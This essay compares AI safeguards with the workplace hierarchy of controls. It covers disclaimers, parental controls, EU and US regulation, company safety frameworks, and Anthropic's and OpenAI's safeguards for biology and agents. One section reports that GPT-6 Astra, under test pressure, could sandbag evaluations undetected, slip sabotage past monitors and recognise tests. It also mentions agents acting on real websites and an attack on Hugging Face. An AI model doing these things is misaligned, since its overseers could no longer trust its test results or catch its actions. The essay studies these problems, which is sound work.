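Chatbots now rarely warn users that they are not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, asked successive generations of models the same 500 medical questions. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For questions about medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

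The study counted disclaimers and did not measure whether their absence harmed anyone. People may also learn to skip a stock phrase that appears on every answer. More accurate models need fewer warnings per answer, but users cannot easily tell which answers are wrong.

A warning about a specific answer seems more useful. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they relied less on its mistakes, although they still followed some of them. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. To give such warnings in practice, a model has to express doubt about the answers that are likely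 to be wrong.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Many users already know they are talking to a machine, so reminding them does not correct a false belief. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, told some of their 98 participants that they would be talking to a chatbot and the others that they would be talking to a person. All of them actually talked to a person. Those who believed they had confided in a chatbot benefited emotionally about as much as the others, so believing that a partner is artificial need not prevent an emotional response to it.

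In a larger set of nine studies with 6,282 participants, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) did find that people felt more supported by the same AI-written responses when they thought a human had written them. A reminder might therefore weaken an attachment somewhat, but the studies mostly involved brief exchanges with people who had no long relationship with a chatbot.

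Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that repeated reminders could hurt isolated users. Someone who turns to a chatbot because no person is available may be distressed to hear again that nobody is there. Their argument is based on related research rather than a trial of reminders, but it is a reason to test reminders on lonely or suicidal users before making them standard.

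### Parental controls and the case against OpenAI

Parental controls depend on a parent turning them on and a child not getting round them. OpenAI introduced them for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent could block use at certain hours, switch off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the company's reviewers thought the teenager was in acute distress. The teenager had to agree to link the accounts and could unlink them later, although the parent would be notified. A Washington Post columnist who tested the controls got round them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

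Most families may never turn such controls on. Evan Spiegel, who runs the messaging app Snapchat, told US senators in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used it and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Worried parents may be more willing to supervise their children's use of a chatbot than of Snapchat. But children whose parents have little time or don't know about the chatbot are probably the least likely to be covered, and they may be among those who most need protection.

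Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company misrepresented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that it fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

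The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. In its reply, OpenAI compares its protections with those of other companies, which leaves open whether they are good enough. The allegation about how OpenAI presented its product also matters for warnings in general, because a user who has heard that a chatbot is safe has less reason to heed a warning or look for the parental controls.

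### People who never see the warning

A warning can help only the people who see it. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain can read a disclaimer and call a doctor. In a phone scam written by AI, the scammer sees the chatbot's terms of use, but the victim does not. The thirty organisations in the espionage campaign were in the same position as the scam victim. A usage policy may protect such victims indirectly, but only if the developer enforces it.

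An employer can give a respirator to everyone in a workshop who might breathe solvent fumes, but an AI developer doesn't know whom its customers might harm and has no way to equip them. Organisations that these people rely on have to protect them instead, such as a bank that delays a suspicious transfer or a hospital that keeps its software up to date.

### Societal resilience

Researchers call this wider protection societal resilience. An early statement of the idea, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), observes that most approaches to AI risk try to change which capabilities developers build and who can use them. This gets harder as more developers become able to build the same capabilities, and it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The paper proposes also reducing the damage a capability does once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them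 and remedying their effects. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, defence could mean finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them, and remedy could mean restoring a hospital's records from a backup.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so protection that depends on every developer behaving well, or on keeping models from people who would misuse them, will sometimes fail. They still count aligning models as one of many defences.

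Their second reason is that AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its capabilities improve. They think slowing AI down can provide time, but institutions have to use it to reform. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside and those who treat existing institutions as fixed.

The argument about availability is strong for misuse, because patching servers and screening DNA orders work as well against an attacker with an open-weight model as against one with a Claude account. The Frontier Model Forum recommends societal measures against biological misuse alongside technical safeguards. Developers can support these societal measures by sharing information about attacks and giving early warning of new capabilities.

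The argument about slow change also weakens the case for relying on resilience. If organisations adapt more slowly than AI improves, hospitals and small firms may take years to strengthen their defences, while a criminal group can adopt a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably answer that this is why organisations have to start now. But resilience would still give little protection in the months after a capability appears, when most of the protection has to come from safeguards on the model itself.

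Resilience measures also span more than one level of the hierarchy. A mask or a habit of checking suspicious calls is PPE, the bottom level, because the exposed person has to use it. Automatic DNA screening and a bank's block on unusual payments work without the victim doing anything, so they are engineering-level safeguards even though they operate on the exposed side. For people who never use the AI system, these automatic safeguards are likely to be more dependable than advice to be careful, though someone other than the developer usually has to pay for them.

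## Do laws, standards and company safety frameworks require the ordering?

Some workplace laws require employers to use higher-ranked controls first, or prove that they can't. The main AI rules in the EU and California are looser. The EU AI Act sets out a similar order for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, but those rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must reduce risks to an acceptable level, but they largely choose both the level and the safeguards.

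### Who has to prove that a better control was infeasible

Cutting stone releases fine silica dust, which damages the lungs and can cause cancer. OSHA's *Respirable crystalline silica*, a binding US rule, limits a worker's average exposure over an eight-hour shift to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The employer must reach that limit with engineering controls and safer working methods "unless the employer can demonstrate that such controls are not feasible". If these measures reduce exposure but not to the limit, the employer must still use them and add respirators.

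The rule defines exposure as what a worker would breathe without a respirator. Suppose the air in a workshop contains 400 micrograms of dust, and a respirator would block 90% of it. The worker would breathe only 40, which is below the limit, but the exposure still counts as 400. If ventilation can bring that down to 80, the employer has to install it and then provide respirators as well.

The employer also has to describe the controls for each dusty task in a written plan, review the plan every year, and show it to workers or OSHA on request. But the rule enforces only part of the hierarchy. It ranks engineering controls and working methods together, above respirators, and doesn't require the employer to look first for a material without silica.

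British law starts higher in the hierarchy. *Prevention or control of exposure to substances hazardous to health*, a regulation on dangerous substances at work, requires employers to prevent exposure where this is reasonably practicable, preferably by substitution. Where it isn't, they must apply other controls "in order of priority", with protective equipment last and only in addition to the rest. For substances that cause cancer, they must also enclose the process completely where that is reasonably practicable.

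A duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" lets an employer weigh cost against risk. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer on trial for failing in such a duty has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells inspectors in its guidance to check that the employer has recorded how far it considered prevention and substitution. An inspector can therefore fault an employer who never considered them, even if no one has fallen ill.

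### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 is the closest that EU AI law comes to a ranked duty. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. When providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, choose safeguards, they have to ensure that:

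1. design and development eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible;
2. where appropriate, mitigation and control measures address the risks "that cannot be eliminated";
3. the organisations using the system get the required information and, where appropriate, training.

The list in Article 9 closely follows the three-step method from product safety. Its second item implies an order because it covers only the risks that remain after elimination, although the article doesn't include the British phrase "in order of priority". The third item, on information, applies however good the design is, so information supplements the other steps and can't replace them.

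The first item is weaker than it looks because it allows reduction as well as elimination. Suppose a program that ranks job applicants uses their home addresses, and this puts applicants from some ethnic groups at a disadvantage. The provider could remove the address field, or keep it and adjust the scores. Both are design changes, and Article 9 does not state a preference between them. But a provider that only warned employers about the bias would struggle to argue that it had complied, since deleting the field is technically feasible.

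Article 9 is less clear about when a provider may stop reducing risks. An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce them "as far as possible". The final text requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges. On a strict reading, a provider must keep improving the design as long as that is technically feasible, even if the risk is already acceptable. On a looser reading, acceptability is the goal and the three items only guide the choice of safeguards. Another paragraph of Article 9 gives the looser reading some support by mentioning "achieving an appropriate balance" between measures.

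Article 9 also has no equivalent of Section 40. It requires the provider to document its risk management, which gives a regulator records to examine, but it doesn't require the provider to prove that elimination was infeasible.

None of this applies yet. The rules were due to cover many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

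### The EU code for general-purpose models

A chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system under the Act merely because it could help someone make a weapon. Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developers' duties include reducing possible systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks specific to these models), reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls.

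A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. It may also show this in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

The code requires a result and lets developers choose how to achieve it. Its main commitment on safeguards, as presented by the Future of Life Institute, is to implement "appropriate safety mitigations" throughout a model's life so that systemic risks are acceptable. The code lists data filtering only as an option. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from the Dutch responsible AI organisation ALLAI, similarly lists filtering and cleaning training data among the measures that appropriate safeguards "can include".

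The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a procedure in which a developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. A developer that finds an unacceptable risk that its model will help with biological weapons could add a classifier, find that the risk is now acceptable, and release the model. It would have followed the procedure without considering whether to filter the training data.

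The timing also makes filtering less likely. Developers must do the full assessment at least before the model goes on the market, by which point pretraining is over. They must also run lighter tests during development and estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. A developer could use that estimate to decide whether to filter before training its next model, but the chapter doesn't require this.

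The drafters left the choice open because, as the chapter acknowledges, finding the most effective methods is still "an evolving challenge". The chapter encourages developers to find more efficient methods that are at least as safe. It also favours targeted safeguards that keep useful abilities, such as ones that reduce biological risks without making a model much worse at medicine. A fixed ranking could push developers towards removing abilities broadly where a narrower barrier would do. This fits Ziosi and colleagues' doubt about ranking AI safeguards by effectiveness in advance.

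The code allows this freedom to choose, but CSET judges that it still goes far beyond current industry practice. The bigger difference from workplace law is who sets the target. OSHA sets the limit for silica, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that the US aviation regulator, not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Under the code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them.

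### What AI standards add

International standards don't fill this gap. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) found that most AI risk standards were developed for narrow systems, before general-purpose models became common. They name two from 2023, ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk and ISO/IEC 42001 on running an AI management system.

They also contrast two traditions of risk management. Guide 51, which contains the three-step method, deals with harm to people and ranks the ways of reducing it. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on their objectives, and its options for treating a risk include accepting it or transferring it to someone else. A company that buys insurance against lawsuits has treated a risk under ISO 31000, but its users are no safer. A developer's claim to follow a recognised risk standard is therefore weak evidence that it has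 looked for a way to remove the hazard.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but the law increasingly relies on them. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so the wording of these documents has legal consequences, at least in California.

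METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. The three largest developers of advanced models used a similar structure, in which a dangerous capability triggers a need for safeguards.

| Framework | Trigger | What the company then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A "Capability Threshold" | Safeguards intended to reduce risk to "acceptable levels" |
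| OpenAI, version 2 | "High" capability before release, or "Critical" capability during development | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A "Critical Capability Level", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation | Measures to reduce that risk |

These provisions set an outcome without favouring removing a capability over guarding it. METR also takes the capability as given when it defines safeguards for released models as measures to prevent unauthorised use of a model's dangerous capabilities.

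The frameworks come closest to elimination in their conditions for halting release or development. Nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, usually when a dangerous capability appears before adequate safeguards are ready. Meta, for instance, commits to stopping development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. These companies plan to use barriers first and stop only if the barriers aren't good enough, which reverses the order of the hierarchy.

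A threshold could still encourage removal indirectly. If filtering keeps a model below the threshold, the company avoids the cost of running the safeguards that the threshold would trigger. This only works if the tests can detect a capability that is hidden or easy to restore. Seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

### How evaluators scored the frameworks

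Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and assign responsibility for them. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

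Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices among the twelve companies would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors. The median score for treating risks, which includes the choice of safeguards, was 21%.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, and Stelling and colleagues accept that they may be natural in such a young field. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, so they may understate or overstate how careful a company is in practice.

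A perfect score would not show that a company followed the hierarchy. The benchmark sorts safeguards into information security, measures against misuse (such as fine-tuning and filters on inputs and outputs), and processes for demonstrating safety. It has no separate category for keeping a capability out of the model. The evaluators drew on industries where the ordering is familiar, but their benchmark doesn't rank one kind of safeguard above another.

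They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Many promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance, and several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate", so SB 53's penalty may have little effect on a framework written this way.

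### What a duty to justify would change

| Who | What they must do | Is there an order? |
|---|---|---|
| US employers with silica dust | Meet OSHA's exposure limit | Yes; the employer must show that higher controls are infeasible |
| British employers using hazardous substances | Prevent exposure or control it adequately | Yes; the accused must prove that more was not reasonably practicable |
| Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Reach a risk "judged to be acceptable" | Yes, in a loose form; Article 9 places no burden of proof |
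| Developers following the EU code for advanced models | Keep systemic risks acceptable by their own criteria | No |
| Large developers of advanced models under SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Only if the company writes one in |

Lawmakers could require developers to justify their choice of safeguards without forcing them to remove anything. A developer could still choose a classifier over data filtering, but it would have to record that it had considered filtering and explain why it decided against it. The EU code already requires developers to give their reasons for releasing a model, but not for choosing one kind of safeguard over another.

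In the biological weapons case, cost would be a weak reason not to filter, because filtering added so little computation in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer would have to argue instead that filtering made the model worse at vaccine research or left too much dangerous knowledge in place. An outside expert could check either argument against test results. The developer would also have to write its explanation before pretraining, while it could still choose to filter, which would make up for the code's full assessment coming so late.

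The effect of a duty like this depends on how well regulators can check compliance. A developer knows far more about its training data than a regulator does, and could write a plausible explanation of infeasibility for every model. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to pay more for technical talent.

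The duty would also have to specify the hazard. OSHA's rule identifies silica as the hazard, so an employer can't claim that the problem is careless workers. Without a similar provision, a developer could call malicious users the hazard and go straight to barriers.

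## Do the safeguards that labs use follow the ordering?

No law requires the developers of the most advanced models to start at the top of the hierarchy, but they could choose to. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly don't seem to do so. Both companies leave the dangerous ability in the model and rely on barriers, behavioural training and monitoring to guard against biological misuse and unwanted actions by agents. It is harder to tell whether they first considered removing the ability, because outsiders rarely see the options a company rejected.

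### Three ways to follow an ordering

A developer can follow the hierarchy in one sense and ignore it in another, so it helps to apply three separate tests:

1. **Count:** What share of the safeguards belongs at each level?
2. **Weight:** Which level does the developer's case for safety mainly rest on? A safeguard carries a lot of weight if the developer would have to withdraw the system when it failed.
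3. **Sequence:** Did the developer consider elimination and substitution before it chose barriers and rules?

Suppose a workshop looks for a way to avoid degreasing its parts, finds none, encloses the solvent tank and then puts up nine safety posters. The workshop considered elimination first, and nearly all the protection comes from the enclosure, which is an engineering control. Counting the controls would still make the workshop look bad, because nine of the ten are administrative.

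Sequence is closest to what NIOSH asks of employers. Count is the easiest to measure and tells us the least.

### 831 proposed measures

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* lists 831 measures that experts have proposed and sorts them into four categories. It draws the measures from 13 documents that governments, standards bodies and research organisations published between 2023 and 2025.

| Category | Measures | Share | Largest groups |
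|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing, data governance, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management, board oversight |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure, documentation |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Safety engineering, security of models and infrastructure |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | Quality assurance, communications |

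The categories describe the kind of work a measure requires, not how it acts on a hazard, so the 12% can't be read as engineering safeguards and everything else as administration. Data governance counts as an operational process, but it includes removing harmful content from training data, which would be elimination if it worked. Training a model to behave well counts as technical, though it may work more like a rule. Access management covers both locks and policies. Documenting a model's limitations protects people only if someone reads the document and acts on it.

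Measures at the top two levels, which remove or replace a hazard, are most likely to be in the subcategories for data governance (57 measures), decisions about whether to continue development (31) and model safety engineering (38). Even if every measure in these subcategories belonged at the top two levels, they would make up only 15% of the total. The true share is probably much lower, since data governance also covers privacy and legal compliance.

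*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* cautions that how often a type of measure appears need not reflect its importance or adoption. Only nine of the 831 measures concern model alignment, although OpenAI treats alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour by its models. The measures are also proposals, which nobody has to adopt. The counts depend, too, on how finely each document divides its advice. Two documents, from a US standards agency and the British government, supply 373 of the measures, or 45%, while a draft of the EU code for general-purpose models supplies 16.

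### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

The next table sorts the main safeguards that the two companies have described for their recent models by their level in the hierarchy. The companies do not use these levels. The table applies the two-question rule and, as a precaution, puts behavioural training at the administrative level. It leaves out protections against the theft of model weights.

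| Hazard and model | Engineering level | Administrative level |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, Claude | Classifiers that send flagged requests to a weaker model; a lock on the less restricted version | Refusal training; vetting of organisations that want the less restricted version; staff review of flagged conversations |
| Biological misuse, GPT | Classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers | Refusal training; stricter refusals for users flagged as high risk |
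| Agent actions, Claude | No live internet in internal evaluations; containment on managed computers; a classifier that blocks actions | Behavioural training; review of code changes; monitoring afterwards |
| Agent actions, GPT | Sandboxes; blocking safeguards | Alignment training; an alignment test before internal use; a restricted first period of internal use; monitors that alert staff |

The Claude rows describe the Fable and Mythos series, whose latest versions came out on 9 November 2026. The GPT rows describe GPT-6 Astra, from September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November.

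Twelve of the 20 entries are administrative and eight are engineering. The NHS teams relied more heavily on administrative controls, which made up 35 of the 42 they planned. The exact counts mean little, because they depend on how safeguards are grouped. Counting OpenAI's stricter refusals as part of its ordinary refusal training, for instance, would remove an entry without changing anyone's protection. It matters more that neither company's list has an entry at the top two levels.

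### An open-weight model with filtered data

OpenAI used a higher-level safeguard for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. The model card reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also retrained a copy to be as capable in biology as possible, as an attacker might, and found that the copy stayed below its "High" threshold.

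With open weights, more of the protection has to be in the model itself. The filter may not explain much of the test result, though, because gpt-oss-120b was also generally less capable than OpenAI's best models at the time.

### Undisclosed filtering and missing filtering

The section on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a filtering process but gives only one example of what the process reduces, personal information. It doesn't mention biological material, but OpenAI may still filter it, since the company listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material among the things it filtered out for GPT-4o in 2024. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also mentioned safety filtering of the training data without naming the subjects Google removed.

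Any filtering the companies did has not removed their models' biological capabilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of OpenAI's model that shared a checkpoint (a saved version of the trained model) but had different safeguards, including one variant with no biological safeguards. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, found that the model remained highly capable on its biology benchmarks. OpenAI rates the model "High" for biological and chemical capabilities.

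The model behind Claude Fable 5.2 has the biology and cybersecurity abilities that Fable's safeguards restrict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in both areas, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos. Anthropic could not offer these organisations the restricted abilities through Mythos if it had kept them out of the model.

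### Results of the three tests

| Case | Count | Weight | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, Claude | 2 engineering, 3 administrative | Engineering: classifiers | Undetermined |
| Biological misuse, GPT | 1 engineering, 2 administrative | Engineering: classifiers, on the evidence of one outside test | Undetermined |
| Biological misuse, gpt-oss-120b | 1 aimed at elimination, 1 administrative | Lack of ability | Used a higher level; reasoning unknown |
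| Agent actions, Claude | 3 engineering, 3 administrative | Engineering, for internal evaluations: isolation | Isolated agents after incidents |
| Agent actions, GPT | 2 engineering, 4 administrative | Administrative: alignment training | Tightened isolation after an incident |

### Where the weight falls in biology

Anthropic says it can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's safeguards, so if they failed, its reason for the general release would no longer hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes one model in two forms, and Fable 5.1 kept the biological safeguards that Anthropic had built for Fable 5.

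When a classifier detects a restricted biology task, Anthropic re-routes the request from Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. This safeguard belongs at the engineering level, although it resembles substitution because a less dangerous model gives the answer. Fable 5 still has the capability and receives any request the classifier misses, so the protection depends on the classifier.

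A barrier like this is easy to adjust. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, two months after its release, to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic had instead filtered the knowledge out of the training data, it could not have restored it so selectively without more training.

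SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its classifiers. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused all of them. So on that task, nearly all the refusals came from the classifiers rather than from refusal training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without classifiers.

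One safeguard stopped what another missed, which is how defence in depth is meant to work. But counting safeguards can mislead, because the early variant had two and only one of them worked on this task.

### Where the weight falls for agents

OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour by its models, and describes monitoring as an additional layer. It has evidence that alignment has improved. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. On one set of prompt injection tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

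Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. Monitoring, the layer behind the training, also became weaker. When testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the trend continued in the next version, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises as reporting more signs that the model recognised tests and, in some of them, a greater ability to evade monitoring of its written reasoning.

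Two safeguards protect much better than one only if they tend to fail for different reasons. OpenAI's two main layers against misbehaviour by agents, training and monitoring, share a weakness. A model that can recognise a test and control what it writes makes the results of its training look better and makes monitoring less likely to catch what the training missed. This is a reason to rely more on sandboxes and permissions.

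OpenAI does use those barriers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment once customers have the model. It calls this defence in depth. Limiting an agent's access is probably easier during research than once customers are paying for it to get things done.

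### What the companies considered first

Anthropic and OpenAI both moved up the hierarchy in their internal work with agents only after something went wrong. Anthropic disconnected its internal evaluations from the live internet after Claude acted on real websites. OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and evaluation after the cyberattack on Hugging Face, and paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet its new requirements. Either company may have discussed stronger isolation beforehand, but if so, it decided to run its agents without that isolation.

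OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, a better barrier was technically feasible, and the company had protected its customers' use of its models better than its own.

The biology decisions are harder to judge. Anthropic has studied both data filtering and removable modules, so its researchers know about these alternatives. That doesn't show whether the company considered them before it trained Fable, or why it would have rejected them.

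Better records could settle this question in future. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for an advanced model. It treats full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear power, as an aspiration. Developers could use these documents to explain why they rejected a higher-level safeguard, but documents written at that stage would come too late to affect how pretraining data is filtered.

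### Do other reports describe the same pattern?

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on its members' practices sorts safeguards into five types:

- limits on capability, such as data filtering and unlearning
- behavioural training
- automatic detection and intervention
- access controls
- help for outside defenders, such as shared information about threats

Only the first of these acts at the top of the hierarchy, and the Forum writes that developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations". This matches the pattern at Anthropic and OpenAI, both Forum members. The Forum speaks for the companies it describes, so its account is not fully independent evidence, but the companies had no obvious reason to understate their use of filtering.

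The Forum also describes a process in which developers are unlikely to consider elimination early. They first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and only then choose safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By the time they have a finished model to assess, the easiest time for elimination has passed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows the same order, presenting its assessments of the model's capabilities before its chapter on safeguards.

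The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by independent experts, gives an example of this process. After tests could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, several companies added safeguards to those models and released them in 2025.

### Why developers start lower down

The cost of retraining is a good explanation for labs' choice of safeguards for a model that already exists. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November, eleven days before the public release. A company can improve refusals or adjust a classifier in a week, but removing knowledge by filtering means pretraining the model again, which is expensive and slow. Retraining costs explain much less about the choice of safeguards for the next model, because filtering adds little to the cost of a training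 run that is going ahead anyway.

Labs may also discover a dangerous capability too late to follow the ordering, at least in cybersecurity. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI released the model 16 days later, which was too little time to redesign its training data.

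In biology, by contrast, surprise is a weak excuse, because the hazard has appeared in one model after another. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in that field in July 2025, and it had good reason to expect the same of later, more capable models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some organisations already forecast risks to plan when they will need safeguards. A company could use similar forecasts to decide when to consider filtering.

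There is stronger evidence that developers want to keep these abilities because customers value them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, evaluates the model's benefits in medicinal chemistry and genomics and lists trust-based access among its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum had suggested specialised models with *less* dangerous knowledge, but OpenAI built a specialised model for biologists and restricted who may use it. Anthropic's verification programme for Mythos also serves customers who want these abilities. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to testers at first and then extend access to more defenders.

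Commercial value and public benefit are hard to separate here. A model that helps design medicines earns money because it is useful, and patients would lose some of that benefit if OpenAI removed its knowledge of biology. These products show that the companies value the ability, but not that revenue determined their choice of safeguard. They also don't explain why a model for the general public needs the same knowledge as a model for vetted biologists. One answer is that training two large models costs far more than putting a classifier in front of one. Removable modules like GRAM's could reduce that cost if they work on production models.

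The companies explain this by saying that methods for removing capabilities are weak. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can implement and assess safeguards around a finished model more reliably than these methods. Experiments on unlearning support this, but the case against filtering training data is weaker. The Forum published its report in June 2025, before the more encouraging results in *Deep Ignorance*, but those results come from models much smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra.

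OpenAI's history with filtering fits more than one of these explanations. If the company still filters biology data and its models reach "High" anyway, filtering doesn't work well enough at that scale. If it has stopped, perhaps because customers want the knowledge, the method's weakness matters less. It would help outsiders tell which is true if OpenAI published what it filters and how much difference the filtering makes.

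The evidence that competition drives the choice is indirect. SaferAI found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for limits that would also bind their rivals. This suggests that competition makes it hard to delay or withhold a model. Competition less clearly explains why a company would choose a classifier over data filtering, which takes little extra time. A company might fear that filtering would make its model worse at biology than a rival's, but that explanation again depends on the value of the ability.

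A company can disconnect an agent from live websites without retraining it or doing new research, so neither the cost of training nor weak removal methods can explain why companies leave the connection open. For agents, the best-supported explanation is usefulness, since customers want agents that can act on real websites and developers want tests that resemble real use.

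## Where does the comparison with workplace safety break down?

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly leave dangerous abilities in their models and build barriers around them. This is a mistake only if the reasons for putting elimination first in a workshop also apply to AI. Those reasons rest on four premises, all weaker for an AI model than for a tank of solvent. Usually this gives elimination more drawbacks or moves a safeguard to a different level, but the ranking still holds. The main exception is cybersecurity, where a developer that unilaterally removes an ability can leave people less safe.

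### The argument in four premises

The argument for moving AI safeguards up the hierarchy assumes that:

1. the developer can separate the hazard from the benefit;
2. the developer can locate the hazard's source;
3. the hazard does not adapt to the safeguard;
4. whoever removes the hazard controls the supply, so that removing it ends people's exposure.

If all four conditions hold, removing the hazard ends the danger with little sacrifice, while any barrier leaves the hazard in place. They roughly hold for the solvent. Detergent also cleans the parts, everyone knows where the tank is, the vapour doesn't change when someone fits a hood, and the workers breathe only the air in their own workshop.

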